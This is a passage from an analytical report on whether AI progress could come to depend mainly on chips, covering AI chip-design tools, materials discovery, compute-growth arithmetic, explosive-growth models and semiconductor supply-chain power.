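Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. It produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine further tests, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six of the nine. Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's score is a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. The table is consistent with this, since Cadence's tool has a worse score than AlphaChip but much shorter wires.

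The tests can't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's TPU blocks, which are secret. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer option in Google's code that adds another placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. Both sides also have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company that designs chips with AI, while Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

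AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for real products, but there is only weak public evidence that they are better than those from a good conventional tool. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn, and favours methods that learn what makes a layout good from experts' layouts.

Who is right makes little difference to the speed of chip development. If a commercial tool can place the blocks in a minute, AI can save very little computing time at this step, though it could still save engineers' time or produce better layouts.

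### Agents that design chips

Google's AlphaEvolve improves computer code. Language models propose changes, a program tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices, and that Google put the simplified circuit into an upcoming chip. Google didn't say how much power or area the change saves.

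A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described an AlphaEvolve circuit as part of Google's "next-generation TPUs". If it is the same circuit, Google had to work on the rest of the chip for a year or more before it could use the idea. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, work that used to take people months.

Agents can now design a whole processor if it is simple enough. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. Within 12 hours and without human help, the agent produced several complete layouts that should run at 1.48 GHz. *Design Conductor* compares the processor's performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron, a budget laptop chip. The layout is a square only 70 micrometres wide, so about 166,000 would fit in the area of an H100. The agent also had the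 advantage that many designs for this type of processor, RISC-V, are public.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a similar processor and tested their work on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that software can reconfigure. This let them measure a design on real hardware and find faults in its logic quickly, without waiting for a factory to make the chip. An FPGA can't show how fast the final chip would be or how much power it would use. A person still suggested the main directions, such as running several instructions at once, and decided when to stop.

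Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, and all three now sell agents that operate the software. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* notes that all the published speed-ups come from these companies or their customers, often with different baselines. Empyrean, a Chinese competitor, claims that its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one. ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi* reports a smaller gain for Fujitsu, which used Synopsys's agent and became 10 to 30% more productive at writing RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic.

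If writing RTL took six months of a two-year project, a 30% productivity gain would save about six weeks, which is useful but only 6% of the project's length.

Conventional design tools check everything the agents propose. This catches many mistakes but limits the agents to the speed of the tools. Downing (2026) reports in *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* that a single run can take hours or days. Cadence says that Maestro, its set of models trained for chip design, gives results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model. Better proposals could reduce the number of slow runs, though Cadence's figure doesn't measure that reduction.

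Synopsys plans to make its agents generally available by the end of 2026, but engineers will keep the power to approve each stage, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). This caution makes sense because a mistake that reaches the factory is expensive. Agents may also improve more slowly at chip design than at ordinary programming because companies keep their best designs secret, which is partly why Chen and colleagues call for open datasets and shared tests.

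Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded in late 2025, makes the most ambitious promise. The company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation within two months of launching, according to Ricursive Intelligence (2026). Designers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and improve each separately, but Ricursive says its system improves the whole chip at once. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie talks about designing a chip in a week, which would make it worthwhile to design chips for much smaller markets.

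As of January, Ricursive had no commercial chip and had published no test results, according to CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. The main evidence that its founders can use AI to design chips is their work on AlphaChip, and that evidence is disputed.

Suppose Ricursive succeeds. If design takes a year and making the first chips takes 16 weeks, the cycle takes 68 weeks. Cutting design to one week would reduce this to 17 weeks, four times as fast. This is the best case for AI in chip research, because design makes up most of the cycle and is done almost entirely on computers.

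However, engineers often find a fault in the first chips and have to make a corrected version, which would add another 16 weeks and almost double the new cycle. Once design is fast, an agent that catches faults before manufacturing is more useful than one that designs even faster.

OpenAI says its own models helped it get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. This is more relevant than most of the figures above because it covers nearly the whole design stage of a real AI chip. However, OpenAI hasn't shown how long the work would have taken without AI.

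### Faster simulation

Chipmakers also use computers to study materials and manufacturing steps before trying them. One common method, density functional theory, calculates how electrons behave in a material to predict its properties. NVIDIA reports that it and Applied Materials cut the time for one such calculation from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on a single B200 chip, a speedup of roughly 55 times.

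The 55-fold speed-up is the companies' own figure, and Nvidia sells the B200. The practical benefit also depends on the baseline, since a chipmaker with thousands of processor cores could have run many calculations at once. The time a calculation takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a 55-fold speed-up lets engineers simulate only about 3.8 times as many atoms in the same time.

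Nvidia achieved this large gain without AI, by writing better software for a conventional calculation and running it on a better chip. Ginestra, Applied Materials' program for predicting how defects affect a transistor, now runs up to 10 times faster for the same reasons, also without AI. Better chips can therefore speed up research on the next generation of chips even if AI contributes nothing.

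AI plays a larger part in simulating the inside of a chipmaking machine, where gas flow, heat and chemical reactions affect each other. Applied Materials simulates these processes, and Nvidia's software uses the results to build a model that responds almost immediately when an engineer changes a setting. The companies say simulations of the wafer's surface run up to 35 times faster, so work that took days now takes less than a day.

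AlphaEvolve has helped in a different way, by improving simulation software. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve made lithography simulations several times faster for Substrate, an American start-up that wants to print chips with X-rays. AlphaEvolve also made a neural network that predicts the forces between atoms about four times faster for Schrödinger, a company that sells chemistry software. Networks like this learn to reproduce the results of slower calculations, which lets researchers screen far more candidate materials.

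None of these companies gives a figure for how much sooner a new process reaches the factory.

### Materials that AI found

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-known attempt to find new materials with AI. It used a neural network to predict which crystals would be stable, checked the predictions with density functional theory, and trained the network on the results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that were the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

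In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many of the crystals were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds without human help. Software chose a recipe based on published research, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a neural network used X-ray measurements to identify the product. If a recipe failed, the software tried another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

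Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They found serious problems with the X-ray analysis. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real samples similar elements often mix at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of mixing. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

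The A-Lab showed that robots can run experiments around the clock. But automated experiments are only as useful as the measurements used to evaluate them. If a laboratory misidentifies its products, automation will make it produce wrong results faster.

Newer laboratories try to get more information from each experiment. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that made tiny semiconductor crystals in a liquid flowing through a narrow tube. It continuously changed the ingredients and measured the results, collecting at least ten times as much data as earlier systems, which waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. Google DeepMind has announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

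Investors have put large sums into using AI to speed up materials research. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the work on GNoME, raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Periodic Labs said at its launch that it was helping a chipmaker with a heat problem, mainly by training AI to interpret the chipmaker's experimental data. CuspAI, a British company, raised $100 million the same year. Its customers describe the properties they need, and its models propose materials that might have them, which is the reverse of GNoME's approach.

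It is hard to rule out that a production chip already contains a material found by AI, because chemical suppliers keep their recipes secret. Merck's EMD Electronics told a panel at the CES 2026 trade show that it uses AI to design materials, test them and prepare them for mass production. In McKinsey's account of the panel, the company doesn't name any resulting product, although it would have good reason to advertise one.

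A completely new material is unlikely to reach chip factories soon, even if AI speeds up its discovery. EMD's Suresh Rajaraman said that moving from the laboratory to high-volume manufacturing can take a decade or more. At that pace, a crystal that the AI model GNoME predicted in 2023 would reach factories in 2033 or later. An AI-designed variant of a chemical that fabs already use could get there much sooner, because it might work with existing machines.

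A chip material also has to meet many requirements beyond being a stable crystal. The A-Lab made powders in furnaces, while a fab needs smooth films a few nanometres thick, often made at temperatures low enough not to damage wiring already on the chip. If AI only supplies more candidates, it will speed up a step that was never especially slow.

### From a faster task to a faster path

If a new material takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the factory, and two of those years are spent on simulation, instant simulation would still leave eight years. A 55-fold speed-up would be almost as good, since it would cut the two years to about two weeks. Any further speed-up could save at most those two weeks.

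The general formula is Amdahl's law, which Lambert also uses to argue against a software intelligence explosion:

**new time = old time × (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original total time spent on the task that was sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that task has become. If *p* is 0.2, the new total time can never fall below 80% of the original.

The obvious reply is that better prediction also reduces the number of physical trials. The formula assumes that the other eight years stay the same, but engineers run many trials precisely because they can't predict the results. Suppose that six of those years go to 24 rounds of trials, each lasting three months, and the last two go to installing and approving the process in a factory. (All these numbers are invented.)

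| | Simulation | Trials | Factory work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 2 years | 6 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| Instant simulation | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Simulation as slow as before, but half the trials | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Instant simulation and half the trials | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Instant simulation and a quarter of the trials | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

A slow simulation accurate enough to halve the number of physical trials would help more than an instant one that is only as accurate as today's. Nvidia likewise says its tools reduce the need for costly experiments, but it reports only simulation speed. The number of trial wafers a chipmaker needs before and after adopting the tools would be much better evidence.

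Finding a candidate was the easy part of the switch to hafnium oxide in transistor gates, so an AI that suggested the material would have saved researchers little time. AI could have saved them years by predicting that silicon gates would work poorly with hafnium oxide and recommending the right metals to replace them.

Some trials will still be needed however good the predictions are. A simulation includes only the causes someone has thought to model, and many factory problems come from unexpected contamination or small differences between machines. Very rare faults are also difficult to predict. To confirm that fewer than one transistor in a billion fails, a chipmaker has to make and test billions of them.

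Chips also have to last for years. Manufacturers speed up ageing by running chips at high temperature and voltage, but a standard test still takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AI might shorten the test by learning to recognise early signs of failure, but chipmakers would first have to run many full-length tests to check its predictions.

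## What the shift would do to the pace of capability gains

Losing algorithmic progress would slow AI down less than one might expect, as long as the money keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on chips by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. A thousandfold gain, about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then takes three years. For other growth rates, the time is:

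**years to a thousandfold gain = ln 1,000 ÷ ln(growth factor per year)**

| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, spending and chip performance | about 10× | 3 |
| Algorithms and chip performance | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Spending and chip performance | about 4× | 5 |
| Chip performance only | 1.5× | 17 |

If algorithms stop improving, the next jump in capability takes five years instead of three. If spending also stops growing, it takes 17 years.

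Most of the gain in the five-year case comes from buying more chips, because spending grows about 120-fold while chip performance per dollar grows only about 8-fold. If algorithms stopped improving and these trends continued, further gains would therefore depend mainly on money and factories, and much less on better chips. For better chips alone to make up for the lost algorithmic progress, performance per dollar would have to grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold.

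A 120-fold increase in spending would take a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips today to $1.2 trillion a year. Nobody can sustain that growth for long, and when it slows, the wait lengthens from 5 years towards 17.

A stall in algorithms would hurt ordinary users sooner than the richest developers. The developers could compensate by buying more chips, but users who can't afford AI yet would have to wait longer for its price to fall. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if algorithms and chips both keep improving, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If only chips improve, it will still cost about $88 million in six years and $17 million in ten.

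This arithmetic treats the three factors as independent and has algorithmic progress stopping abruptly, when it would more likely fade over several years. It also leaves out any speedup in research from better AI. The result depends on how fast algorithms are improving now, which is very uncertain. If they improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, losing that improvement only lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 5.2. If the factor is 10, the wait goes from 1.9 years to 5.2, and progress slows by almost two-thirds.

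If each thousandfold gain in effective compute brings the same step in capability, the stall would slow progress from one step every three years to one every five. But Genewein and colleagues also consider that capability may grow in proportion to effective compute. In that case, AI after five years of the stall would be about 1,000 times as capable as today's, instead of 100,000 times.

### If compute slows down first

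*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* considers the reverse case, in which slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress. The forecast uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially.

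The forecast uses the same kind of model as the debate about returns to research, except that the only input to research is compute for experiments. Once growth settles down, the model gives:

**growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute**

As before, *β* describes how much harder ideas become to find. The new term, *λ*, describes how much extra experiments help. If experiments and training keep the same shares of total research compute, everything that drives the time horizon grows in proportion to that total. In the main version of the model, halving the growth rate of compute, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, means the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

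The same rule also applies to a case not in the table above, where spending stops growing but chips keep improving. Compute then grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, and algorithmic gains fall from 3-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. A thousandfold combined gain takes a little over nine years, twice as long as if algorithms had kept improving 3-fold a year.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the final projected year's rate. In this forecast, compute follows its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, after more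 years of slow growth.

The researchers tested the model by comparing LLMs within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms but took different amounts of compute to train. The time horizon grew roughly as a power of compute, as the model requires, over about a 10,000-fold range. Growth slowed slightly at the highest levels of compute, though correcting for how well each LLM's training data matched its size removed part of the slowdown. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

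The bigger problem is that the test doesn't check the forecast's most important assumption, that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. It measures only how compute affects the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. The assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as the researchers acknowledge. In a variant that also counts human researchers, the slowdown is milder if their number keeps growing quickly, and automated researchers might reduce it much further.

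The size of the delay is more useful than the dates. Nobody can yet measure a month-long time horizon, because METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

### Shortages in 2026

More spending buys more compute only if factories can make more chips, and memory makers currently can't keep up with demand. Samsung has already allocated all the HBM4 (the current generation of high-bandwidth memory) that it will make in 2027, according to *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (CNews, 2026). In October 2026, Samsung warned that the shortage would get worse in 2027 and continue in 2028. It has raised its capital spending but doesn't expect to produce more as a result.

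SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, expects the shortage to last even longer (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). One of its new plants will cost $13 billion and won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Root.cz says long-term contracts cover more than half of SK Hynix's planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, whereas CNews describes its output as practically sold out until 2029.

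Memory makers benefit from warnings like these because worried customers sign long contracts, but their sales support the warnings. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 times its level a year earlier. No company expands its factories that fast, so much of the increase must come from higher prices, and money spent on higher prices buys no extra compute.

Besides memory, advanced packaging was already in short supply in 2025, and so were TSMC's processors by April 2026. A new fab or power connection can take four years or more.

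All of these are shortages of output. Engineers know how to make the product, but there aren't enough factories, machines or power lines to make or run as much as customers want. Samsung, for instance, already has a better memory design and plans to start mass-producing this next version, HBM4E, in the first half of 2027. More factories can increase output, but they can't supply missing technology, such as a way to make a 10 nm copper wire conduct better.

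Better technology can make a shortage worse. Samsung's Jaejoong Kim says that HBM4E and HBM5 will need larger dies and noticeably more layers of metal than earlier memory, and he expects this to put a physical limit on supply. As an invented example, if a new die is 20% larger and each wafer needs 20% more time on the machines, the factory gets a sixth fewer dies from each wafer and finishes a sixth fewer wafers a month. Its output of dies falls by about 31%, so each new die has to be 44% better to make up for the loss.

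Factories are full because demand for AI is high, and better algorithms are one reason for that demand, so the shortage doesn't show that the shift has already happened. The shortage also hasn't stopped compute from growing. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate, a factor of 3.3 a year, a thousandfold gain would take just under six years without any help from algorithms.

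Keeping up the pace would be hard. The five-year case in the table requires about 120 times as many chips. AI designers used about 12% of the world's advanced processor output in 2025, so they could get roughly eight times as many processors by taking capacity from phones and laptops. The remaining factor of 15 would require new fabs, and a fab started when algorithms stalled would open at about the time the thousandfold gain was due. Memory has less slack than processors. Samsung is already converting ordinary memory lines to HBM, and Root.cz expects computers, phones and games consoles to become more expensive and scarcer.

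Memory makers also have a reason not to build as fast as they can. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) points to the risk of overcapacity. A plant that opens in 2030 has to recover its cost in the 2030s. If demand for AI has weakened by then, its owner will have spent billions adding to a glut.

### Why progress might speed up again

So far people have been doing the chip research and building the factories. If AI and robots took over that work, today's rates would be a poor guide. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that progress would then accelerate, meaning that each jump in capability would arrive sooner than the last:

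| Feedback loop | Chance of acceleration by itself | Together with the faster loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build factories and more robots, is the most likely to keep accelerating. Research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, but robots can expand production without new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, including more robots, and if they also improve the design of robots a little, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Raw materials might get harder to extract, although Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

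They also estimate that production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold using all the energy of the sun. Growing 100,000-fold would take about 12 and a half years at 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of spending. If a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold gain, that growth is worth less than two such jumps, while their estimate for software is worth four. Factories are the loop most likely to accelerate, but they have the least room to do so unless they can use energy from space.

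To suggest how fast production could grow, Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies, which can roughly double their numbers in a day under good conditions. Each new fly has a brain, so something that computes can also copy itself very quickly. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone gives it, and that factories for general-purpose chips might take longer to copy.

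They call all these numbers very rough. The odds exclude regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow things down, and they apply only once AI does all the work in a loop, which for production includes mining and construction. AI doesn't yet do all the work in the software loop, and by Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it doesn't yet help human researchers enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

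The history of chips is also a reason to doubt that a feedback loop would speed up progress. Chips have had such a loop for decades, since better chips run better chip design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions. Yet compute per dollar has grown at a fairly steady 1.5-fold a year for six decades. The loop may have been too weak because people were still doing most of the work. If so, the question is how much of the work AI would have to take over to make it strong enough.

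Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, try to answer this with a model of the whole economy. In the model, better chips and software help research in every sector, and the extra output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The simplest version of explosive growth reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

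In the model, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to hardware research have diminished slowly. If AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years.

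That last result matters for the shift because it needs very little automation outside software. For hardware progress to start accelerating, AI would only have to do a small part of the work, rather than run whole chip factories, provided that the rest of the work doesn't hold progress back.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Under that assumption, if AI does a tenth of the work in a sector, ten times as much AI labour multiplies output by 10<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.26, and so does every further tenfold increase. This seems wrong for a chip factory. If the factory is waiting 18 months for a lithography machine, a million extra AI engineers would do little to raise its output, and the next million would do even less.

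Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. They warn that an economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth could take many decades to reach it, and they describe their result as a statement about what is possible.

If Tadepalli is right that many mediocre researchers can't replace an exceptional one, extra chips that only run more copies of the same AI will add less than the model predicts.

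The model isn't independent support for the odds in the table. Davidson and colleagues based those odds partly on then-unpublished mathematics by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who both later co-wrote the 2026 paper.

### How long each round takes

In most models of explosive growth, an improvement takes effect as soon as someone makes it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI governance initiative, asks what happens if each round of improvement takes time. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

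An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this matters. Suppose that AI does all the work of improving chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years:

**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4**

In this model, chip speed doubles infinitely many times within four years, so chips become infinitely fast. Nobody believes this would happen, but the model might still fit well for part of that period.

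Now suppose that no round can take less than six months, because somebody still has to make the chips. The first three doublings take three and a half years, as before. After that, chip speed doubles every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Chips are 16 times as fast after four years and about 65,000 times as fast after ten. That is far more than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years, but growth never reaches a singularity.

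Ord proves more generally that growth in rounds can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the generation time is fixed, even enormous and growing gains per round never produce a singularity. If it shrinks fast enough, small gains are sufficient, as long as they add up without limit.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but this software is only a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to EUV lithography takes decades.

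Ord doesn't discuss factories separately, but they seem even harder to speed up than chip research. AI might greatly shorten the five to seven years TSMC needs for a new process. But cutting that to days would require making and installing the machines and testing the chips within days, and a single ageing test now takes six weeks. With realistic hardware delays, the six-year singularity of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues should therefore come later, or not at all.

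*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits how strongly AI can amplify its own progress when research is very fast. In the same model, companies that share improvements can set off self-sustaining progress together even when none of them could do it alone. Improvements in chips may be shared more readily than improvements in algorithms, since Nvidia sells the same chip to every developer that can pay for it, while a company can keep a training method secret.

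A minimum generation time limits the shape of the growth curve much more than its speed. On the path Ord finds plausible, progress starts at its human pace, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, and then settles into a much faster exponential until it reaches a limit. He points out that a tenfold speed-up alone would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without a singularity.

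Growth from a slow loop can also speed up over time. If each new generation of chip factories took four years to build, and the first multiplied the world's chip output by 10, the next by 100 and the third by 1,000, output would grow about 1.8-fold a year at first, then 3.2-fold, then 5.6-fold. Somebody watching the first four years would see slower growth than today's and could easily conclude that AI progress had slowed for good.

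Ord shows that measuring the returns to research over a limited period can't establish whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on later returns and generation times. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and reinforcement learning. After a shift to hardware, the equivalent figures would have to come from TSMC, ASML and the memory makers.

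## Who would control AI progress after the shift

If better chips became the main source of AI progress, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on a few suppliers they don't own, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. This might not spread power more widely, because several of these suppliers have no close competitor and the United States already decides who may buy many of their products.

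### The suppliers that are hardest to replace

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines for chip production. TSMC made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), and had over 60% of the overall contract chipmaking market. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, so TSMC's customers have a slower, riskier alternative.

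SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix was at first the only producer, and demand for HBM has since made it the world's largest maker of working memory, ahead of Samsung.

Four companies dominate AI chip design, but a rich newcomer can have its first chip within two or three years because it doesn't need its own factory. It would probably still rely on design software from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens.

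Japanese companies, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make roughly half of the world's silicon wafers. Japan also supplies most of the light-sensitive coatings for lithography. A fab can switch to a different coating if it retunes and retests the printing step. When Japan tightened exports of three materials for chips and displays to South Korea in 2019, Korean chipmakers found other sources and kept their factories running.

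China made 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium matters less to AI than one might expect from that figure, because the transistors in AI processors are silicon and gallium goes mainly into supporting parts, such as power electronics and the lasers in optical links.

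The times in this table are rough estimates for a competent company with plenty of money, based on how long similar projects have taken.

| Product | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Time for a new rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | All of it | 10 years or more |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC about 90% (2024) | 5–7 years for an existing chipmaker |
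| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them | About 4 years for an existing memory maker, longer for others |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and others | Top four used over 90% of HBM (2025, Epoch AI's estimate) | 2–3 years |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Most of the market | Many years for the newest processes |
| Wafers and lithography coatings | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and other Japanese companies | About half of wafers, most coatings | A few years, largely for testing in fabs |
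| Primary gallium | Chinese refiners | 99% (2025) | A few years |

ASML's history is the best guide to the first row. Its demonstration machines had light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. A brighter source lets a fab print more wafers an hour. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production only in 2018 and 2019. A rival would know that the method works, which ASML didn't, but it would still have to match the mirrors, the lasers and ASML's years of experience in keeping the machines running.

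Gallium is easier to produce outside China. It is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and several other countries produced it before cheap Chinese supplies drove them out of the market.

### The argument that chips would spread power

Davidson and colleagues think power would be most concentrated if AI advanced through software alone. The company with the most chips and the best algorithms would improve its AI faster than anyone else and might pull very far ahead. Most AI chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so control could end up with one country or even one company. They also warn that the leaders of such a company might use AI to stage a coup.

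If progress also depended on chip technology, AI developers would still control AI directly. But the owners of the chip supply chain would gain indirect power, because nobody could sustain the pace of progress without them. Davidson and colleagues name Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as the countries most likely to benefit.

Progress led by factories would involve far more of the economy, including mining, construction and energy. Davidson and colleagues expect China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia to do well in that case, because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive regulations. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democracies, partly because they can hold down consumption and put more of the country's income into new factories. Power might therefore be spread among more countries while each became less free.

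Control would also depend on the order of events. In the "bumpy" scenario, a large software gain comes before progress starts to depend on hardware. If one company had made most of that gain, it would have far better AI than anyone else and could offer to speed up research at TSMC and ASML. It would still need these suppliers, but they would find the offer hard to refuse.

### When more suppliers concentrate power

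Adding another necessary supplier doesn't always spread power. It depends on how much competition there is at each stage.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide a gain among parties that need each other. If the parties join a project one at a time, in random order, each party's share is the probability that its joining makes the project possible.

With one AI developer and one chipmaker, each has half the bargaining power over a project that needs both. With three competing developers and one chipmaker, the chipmaker has three-quarters and each developer a twelfth, because the project can proceed with any one of the developers but not without the chipmaker. If the project also needs lithography machines that only one company makes, that company and the chipmaker have 45% each, and the three developers share the remaining 10%. Adding a second indispensable supplier therefore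 raises the suppliers' combined share from three-quarters to nine-tenths.

If there were three developers, three chipmakers and three machine makers, all nine would have equal shares of power. Power is spread out when buyers have a choice of supplier at every stage, but in today's supply chain they have no choice in at least one stage, EUV lithography.

The example greatly exaggerates what suppliers can do. ASML can't easily threaten to stop selling to TSMC, since it would lose one of its most important customers, and long contracts also limit such threats. Still, the example shows why the number of companies or countries in a supply chain is a poor measure of how dispersed power is.

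AI developers can also take over parts of the supply chain. Google designs its own TPUs, and OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom. A developer with its own design no longer needs Nvidia, but it still needs fabs and memory, so the next step is to reserve them in advance. SK Hynix's customers already do this for memory through long-term contracts. Only very rich companies can commit that much money years ahead, and whatever they reserve is unavailable to smaller developers. Dependence on chips might therefore give the largest AI companies an advantage over their competitors, while also giving suppliers more power over them.

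### American licences for other countries' chips

American fabs made 12% of the world's chips in 2021, down from 37% in 1990, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The United States' power over the supply chain comes mostly from law and from technology that foreign companies can't easily do without.

Under the *foreign direct product rule*, American export controls also apply to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach, including to chipmaking equipment. (The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

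The effects are clearest in a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. A fab or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip at about 16 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had set out ways to show this, including having an independent packaging company confirm that the chip fell outside the limits. Under the new rule, Chinese designers can no longer use that option.

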